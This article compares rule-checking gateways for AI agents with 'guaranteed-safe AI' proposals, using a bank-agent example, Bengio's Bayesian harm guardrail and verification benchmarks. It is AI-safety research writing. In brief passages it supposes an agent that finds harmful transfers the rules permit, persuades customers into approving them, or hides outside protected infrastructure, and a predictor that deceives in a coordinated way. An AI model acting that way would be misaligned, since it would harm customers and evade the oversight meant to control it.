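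Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The change is little evidence for or against guaranteed-safe AI, because his optimism comes mainly from how he expects AI systems to behave without it.

### Tegmark and provable code

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro would avoid running neural networks in critical systems where possible. In their 2023 proposal, as Dalrymple and colleagues summarize it, developers would train a network to do a task, then use automated tools to work out which algorithm it had learned and rewrite that algorithm as ordinary code. An AI would look for a proof that the code meets its specification, and developers would deploy the code instead of the network. Alternatively, an AI could write the code directly.

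Suppose a network has learned to add numbers digit by digit, carrying the one. If the tools can extract this method as a short program, a theorem prover can show that the program is right for numbers of any length. The proof doesn't depend on whether the tools extracted the network's method correctly, because a proof of a faulty program would fail.

Addition is an easy case because its specification is obvious and the algorithm is short. Nobody has a comparable definition of what a pedestrian looks like, so it is unclear what a prover would check in code extracted from a vision network. An algorithm extracted from a large language model might also be too large and messy to be much use.

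Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs about hardware, because attackers have broken into verified software by exploiting the physics of the chips it ran on. They would start with simple sensors, memory and processors that provably meet their specifications and reveal tampering, then combine these into larger systems. Possible early products include DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that stop working outside an approved area. These requirements are much easier to specify than "do no harm", and the products could be useful even if the wider agenda fails.

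The most ambitious world model that Dalrymple and colleagues describe would derive from the laws of physics. They acknowledge that this would take immense computing power, and that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

Tegmark has also proposed banning artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds. The 2024 paper makes the milder proposal that developers should have to show that their system is safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do, if it exceeds some threshold of risk or capability. Since nobody can yet provide such bounds for a general-purpose system, Tegmark's rule would amount to a complete ban until the research succeeds.

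### Bengio and the cautious predictor

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build an AI that estimates how likely an action is to cause harm but has no goals of its own. Another program could then block any action whose estimated risk is too high.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out how such estimates could bound the true risk. Several theories of the world may fit the available data but disagree about whether an action is dangerous. A Bayesian system gives each theory a posterior, which is its probability in light of the data. Suppose three theories have the following posteriors:

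| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 39% | 0.2% |
| C | 1% | 30% |

The weighted average risk is about 0.4%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would allow the action. But if theory C is true, the real risk is 30%. The paper's guardrail uses the highest risk predicted by any theory that is plausible enough. It ranks theories from highest posterior to lowest and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those ranked above it. The guardrail drops theory C and allows the action when α is 0.05, but keeps theory C and blocks the action when α is 0.005.

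This provably works if α is small enough. Let δ be the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. If α is less than δ times the true theory's probability before any data came in, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates the true risk. The proof assumes that the true theory is among those considered.

This protection can block too many actions. The researchers tested it on a simulated agent that chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds, where any reward above a certain size caused an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, which means that a theory with one part in 20,000 of the total posterior could block an action. Over 10,000 runs, very small values of α led to few explosions but blocked almost everything, while large values allowed frequent explosions. Values in between did about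 as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the theories, so although the theorem is sound, its guardrail had no clear advantage even in this toy example.

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is developing the idea into a system called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Before training, software would separate facts from claims by rewriting "X" as "author A wrote X" unless X was directly observed or proven. The predictor would then treat human statements as evidence to explain, not as behavior to imitate. Training would use a fixed dataset and never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, so it would have no incentive to manipulate anyone. A guardrail would withhold an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm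 too much.

The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor. For the harms it considers, such a predictor would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, or be very wrong about some of them. The authors group all possible predictors by how well they score in training, and prove that:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

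Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* limits how much training can increase that share. For illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The authors argue that *R* is tiny because coordinated deception is rare among random predictors, and that *C* is small because training doesn't reward it. Both arguments are plausible, but the strength of the guarantee depends almost entirely on them.

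The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, whereas the 2024 bound applied to the true risk. If the data don't reveal a hazard, the predictor can miss it without violating the guarantee. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of this research. The progress so far is mostly theoretical. The paper gives requirements for the software that separates facts from claims, but no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions. One experimental paper on LawZero's publication list shows that language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity, but it does not test Scientist AI. According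 to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models.

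## The points on which the two approaches differ

Cook and the researchers behind guaranteed-safe AI do not seem to have commented publicly on each other's work, so this comparison draws on their own documents. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent move money for its customers.

### One bank agent, two methods

With Cook's method, the bank starts from its written rules. These might let the agent make a payment only if the customer approved it within the last hour, and forbid it from sending more than $5,000 a day from one account. Amazon's gateway then checks each transfer against a formal version of these rules. If the formal rules match the written ones and every transfer passes through the gateway, no transfer will break the rules, however the agent behaves.

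A fraudster posing as a builder could persuade a customer to pay for repairs that will never happen. If she approved $4,900 a day for 12 days, she would lose $58,800 even though every payment obeyed the rules.

Guaranteed-safe AI would aim to prevent the loss itself. The specification might require each customer to have a chance below one in 100,000 a year of losing a tenth of their savings to fraud through the agent. The world model would have to cover how fraudsters choose targets and how customers respond to warnings. The verifier would then have to prove that the limit holds in that model.

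| | Cook's method | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| What someone has to write | Rules about transfers | A definition of harm and a limit on its probability |
| What the model covers | The request and the agent's earlier actions | Also customers, payees, fraudsters and other banks |
| What the bank learns | Whether the rules permit a transfer | That the risk is below the limit, if the world model is right |
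| Main gap | Harmful transfers that the rules permit | Errors in the world model |
| Available now | Yes | No |

One option in between is to use the statistical models with which banks already score payments for fraud, and add a rule that blocks any payment scoring above a threshold. Cook's method would then guarantee that the agent follows the rule, but not that the scores are accurate.

### Whether proofs about a model carry over to the world

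Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed-safe AI, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world precisely enough to guarantee much about it. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

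Dickson considers biology even harder. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a human body for years to predict exactly what a new virus does to people. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need detailed data on the body's starting state. A multi-year project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Even with a proof, a buyer could not easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

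Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, makes a similar case in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers studied specific threats directly. He thinks building a DNA synthesizer that proves its products safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also thinks neural networks are far too large to verify directly, though the proposals described earlier mostly avoid this problem by checking a network's outputs or replacing it with ordinary code.

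Steve Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists have a complete theory of the forces and particles involved in everyday life, and that engineers have good models of fluids, materials and circuits. He added that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that are easy to verify.

The point about physics doesn't help much, because calculating from the fundamental laws is usually infeasible and engineers rely on measurements instead. The point about design is stronger, because a synthesizer can block a fixed list of known pathogens without a simulation of the body. But Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest bounding the risk from any given DNA sequence, and Dickson's objection is hard to answer for that goal.

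Dalrymple and colleagues would settle for an approximate world model and an upper bound on the probability of harm. Dickson accepts that engineers can estimate failure rates, but he considers an estimate much less valuable than a guarantee. They therefore disagree largely about whether a bound can be both trustworthy and low enough to be useful. A cautious model for the bank could assume that any new payee might be a fraudster. Its bound would be easy to trust, but the agent could hardly pay anyone new. A less cautious model would allow more payments, but the bank would have to trust the model's estimates of how common fraud is.

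The risk that the model is wrong can also exceed the risk bound established by the proof. If the verifier proves a bound of one in a million but the model has a one-in-100 chance of being wrong in a way that matters, the bank can claim only a bound of about 1%, and a tighter proof would barely lower it. Lowering it substantially would require better evidence for the model, which has to come largely from observation and so has some of the weaknesses of testing. Monitors that detect when the model's assumptions fail would help, but only with failures they can recognize in time.

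Amazon has a smaller version of this problem. Its proofs about Cedar, the permissions language, are about a model written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, while customers run a program written in Rust, an ordinary programming language. Pant (2026) said in a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair that the two versions are compared in about 100 million random tests every night. This is strong evidence that they match, and it is easy to gather because both are programs. A bank cannot test a model of its customers this way, because customers are not programs.

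### What counts as harm, and who decides

Cook leaves the definition of good behavior to the customer. A bank, for example, already has policies that its lawyers have approved, so the main task is to translate them correctly, which is itself difficult. Guaranteed-safe AI needs a definition of harm that goes beyond those policies. A large gift to a grandchild might be generous or reckless, and the giver, the bank and the regulator may disagree about which. Dickson raises the same difficulty with misinformation. A genuine photo can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, and a chatbot's developer cannot know where its replies will end up.

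Even when only computers are involved, it is much easier to prove that a program does its own job than that it harms nothing else. Another participant in the exchange between Dickson and Omohundro gave the example of a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to another company's database and happens to trigger an unknown bug there. To rule this out, a proof would have to cover the code of that database and of every other system the program might affect.

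One answer is to specify less. Omohundro says he focuses on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, with requirements such as "does not leak cryptographic keys", which are closer to Cook's rules than to a general definition of harm. The bank could also write better rules, such as "Leave enough in the account for this month's bills". This protects customers more directly than a daily limit, and the gateway could enforce it if the bank supplied the balance and the scheduled bills. But no such rule can establish whether the builder will do the work.

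The other answer is to have AI write richer specifications for people to audit. In *Clever*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), one of whom works at Amazon, test part of this skill with 161 problems. For each problem, an AI must write a specification that matches one the researchers kept hidden, and then a program that provably satisfies it. The test is sensible, but it requires a correct specification to compare against, and nobody has one for harm to a bank's customers.

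In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, specification and modeling become the bottleneck. They work for a verification company, which gives them an interest in this conclusion, but an audit of theorem-proving benchmarks, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), raises a similar concern. It concludes that proof checking removes many sources of error but does not make a benchmark valid, since the formal statement may not capture what its writer meant. Both approaches face this problem, but guaranteed-safe AI has much more to specify.

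### Many permitted steps and more capable systems

After the builder fraud, the bank could add a monthly limit, because Dogwood's rules can refer to the agent's earlier actions. A fraudster could then spread payments across several payees, and someone would have to anticipate that too. Some harms do not show up in any single customer's history. If a rumor led thousands of customers' agents to move savings out on the same morning, the bank could run short of cash even though every customer was entitled to withdraw.

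Guaranteed-safe AI can limit the harm from a sequence of actions, but it has to do so explicitly. If a guardrail like Bengio's allowed a risk of 0.1% per action, 1,000 actions could carry a combined risk of 63%, by the same arithmetic as Garman's example. Keeping the total below 1% would require a limit of about one in 100,000 per action, which would block more ordinary payments.

The gateway has one clear advantage over a human or AI reviewer when the agent is very capable. Persuasion doesn't work on the gateway, because it only compares a structured request with fixed rules. But the agent could still look for harmful transfers that the rules allow, or persuade a customer to give the gateway a valid approval for one.

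Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI take this problem more seriously, but not all their remedies suit a bank. Dalrymple would keep an untrusted AI sealed off and release only a finished design, whereas a bank's agent has to deal with customers all day. Bengio's predictor fits better because it can assess each action as it comes up. It would have to predict harm well enough to recognize harmful plans made by an agent that may be more capable than its human supervisors.

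Hatfield-Dodds doubts that an AI limited to answering questions would stay limited. Someone could ask it for the best next action, have software carry out the answer, and repeat this in a loop. A guardrail could check every action in that loop, but only if the loop's builder chose to include one. Omohundro acknowledges the related danger that a hostile AI might hide outside the protected infrastructure. His long-term designs require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure. A bank can impose such a condition on its own agent, but imposing it worldwide would take an international agreement that currently looks unlikely.

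### Partial assurance now or a guarantee later

A bank that installs Cook's gateway today benefits even if nobody ever proves anything about fraud. Partial protection is worth buying because, when it fails, the bank can refund customers. Guaranteed-safe AI is meant for systems that could cause catastrophes, where one failure might be irreversible. That risk is a good reason to want a much stronger guarantee, but it is not evidence that one is achievable.

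Dickson expects the guarantees to come too late. He accepts that AI will help with theorem proving, but thinks modeling and specification are harder, since experts have already spent millions of hours on them. He thinks even human-level AI would not be enough, and that by the time a superintelligent system could do the work, the danger would have arrived. Omohundro expected AI to reach the level of a PhD mathematician at theorem proving by 2026, and thought this would quickly lead to safety applications.

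Omohundro was right about theorem proving, and applications to software have followed. World modeling has moved much more slowly, and Dalrymple described his own program's work on it as still theoretical. This fits Dickson's distinction between proving and modeling so far, but strong provers are recent and might still speed up modeling too.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that people might not use verified systems even if they existed. He supports having AI write verified software but doubts that explicit programs can match machine learning at the tasks it does best. If he is right, companies would keep using neural networks for those tasks, and the risks would remain. This objection is strongest against Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace networks with code. It applies less to Dalrymple and Bengio, who would let neural networks do the work and check the results. Still, Dalrymple guesses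 that his method suits tasks worth 5–12% of GDP, which implies strong commercial pressure to use something else for the rest.

The two approaches can coexist, since a bank could buy Amazon's tools while ARIA continues to fund research. They could hinder each other if executives or regulators treated compliance with a rulebook as evidence that a system is safe in the broader sense.

### Common ground in verified software

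Both groups want AI to write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, collects 12,504 formal specifications and tests whether language models can write a program and a proof for each. Models available in 2025 succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. Verus and Dafny hand much of the proof to an SMT solver, while in Lean the model usually has to write out more of it. At the January 2026 workshop where Bursuc and colleagues presented the benchmark, the preceding talk was about a toolkit for producing verified code, mostly by Amazon researchers.

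The scores have since risen sharply. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised, Yao (2026) tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks. The table gives the share that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved within a given number of model calls.

| Calls allowed per task | Arithmetic on very large numbers (62 tasks) | Memory safety and correctness (172) | Data structures and algorithms (189) | All (423) |
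|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 75.0% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| 20 | 32.3% | 89.5% | 86.2% | 79.7% |
| 30 | 67.7% | 94.8% | 92.1% | 89.6% |
| 50 | 87.1% | 96.5% | 96.3% | 95.0% |

Most of the improvement came from how Yao used the model. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of these tasks with nearly the same procedure as in the original study, compared with 22.5% for the older GPT-5. Scores were higher when the model could reason before answering, search a library of existing theorems and build on its earlier attempts. The ten-call run cost about 15 cents per task. Yao left out the Lean tasks whose specifications came from less reliable sources, such as automatic translation from English, so the 95% figure does not cover the whole benchmark.

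Researchers are now building harder tests from real software. Amazon Science's *BenchProofer*, an open-source tool released in November 2026, turns a project's existing tests into verification tasks. For example, a test of a bank's ledger might try a few transfers and check that the total stays the same. The corresponding verification task would be to prove this for every possible transfer, which would expose a program that loses a cent on an amount nobody tested.

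ARIA funded a similar project, Galois' *FVSpec* (2026). Galois collected 11,039 tests from public Python projects that use Hypothesis, a testing library that Hatfield-Dodds maintained. It then used language models to turn 2,772 of the tests into 9,415 Lean challenges. Galois classes 62% of these as hard and describes the benchmark as far from saturated. *FVSpec* cites AI safety proposals that rely on AI-driven verification as part of its motivation, so Amazon and ARIA are backing much the same kind of tool for different reasons.

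Amazon's Project C2 looks for bugs that appear only when events happen in an unusual order. For example, two transfers of $80 might both read a balance of $100 before either subtracts its $80. Brooker (2026), in *Project C2*, notes that three machines running Paxos, a standard procedure for agreeing on a value, can complete a single round in over 90,000 orders, even if no messages are lost or repeated. No person or language model can consider every order separately, so C2 combines language models with mathematical tools such as Lean. It found over 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects, and Amazon also uses it on its own databases and storage. Since November 30, Amazon has been opening it to a limited number of customers.

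Finding these bugs is useful, but we can't tell from them how many remain. Tolmach and Klaus make this point about a similar exercise at Anthropic, where an engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software kit into Lean and got 16 sets of fixes. Testing can also find bugs without formal proof. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, including Hatfield-Dodds, had an AI agent infer what should always be true of a program and check this on many inputs. They found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas.

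Proofs can rule out whole classes of bugs, within stated limits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that programs starting from 239 specified points will not crash or misuse memory. The proofs hold for inputs under 64 MB and assume a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. This world model is small, and it is relatively easy to check because people designed both the processor and the operating system.
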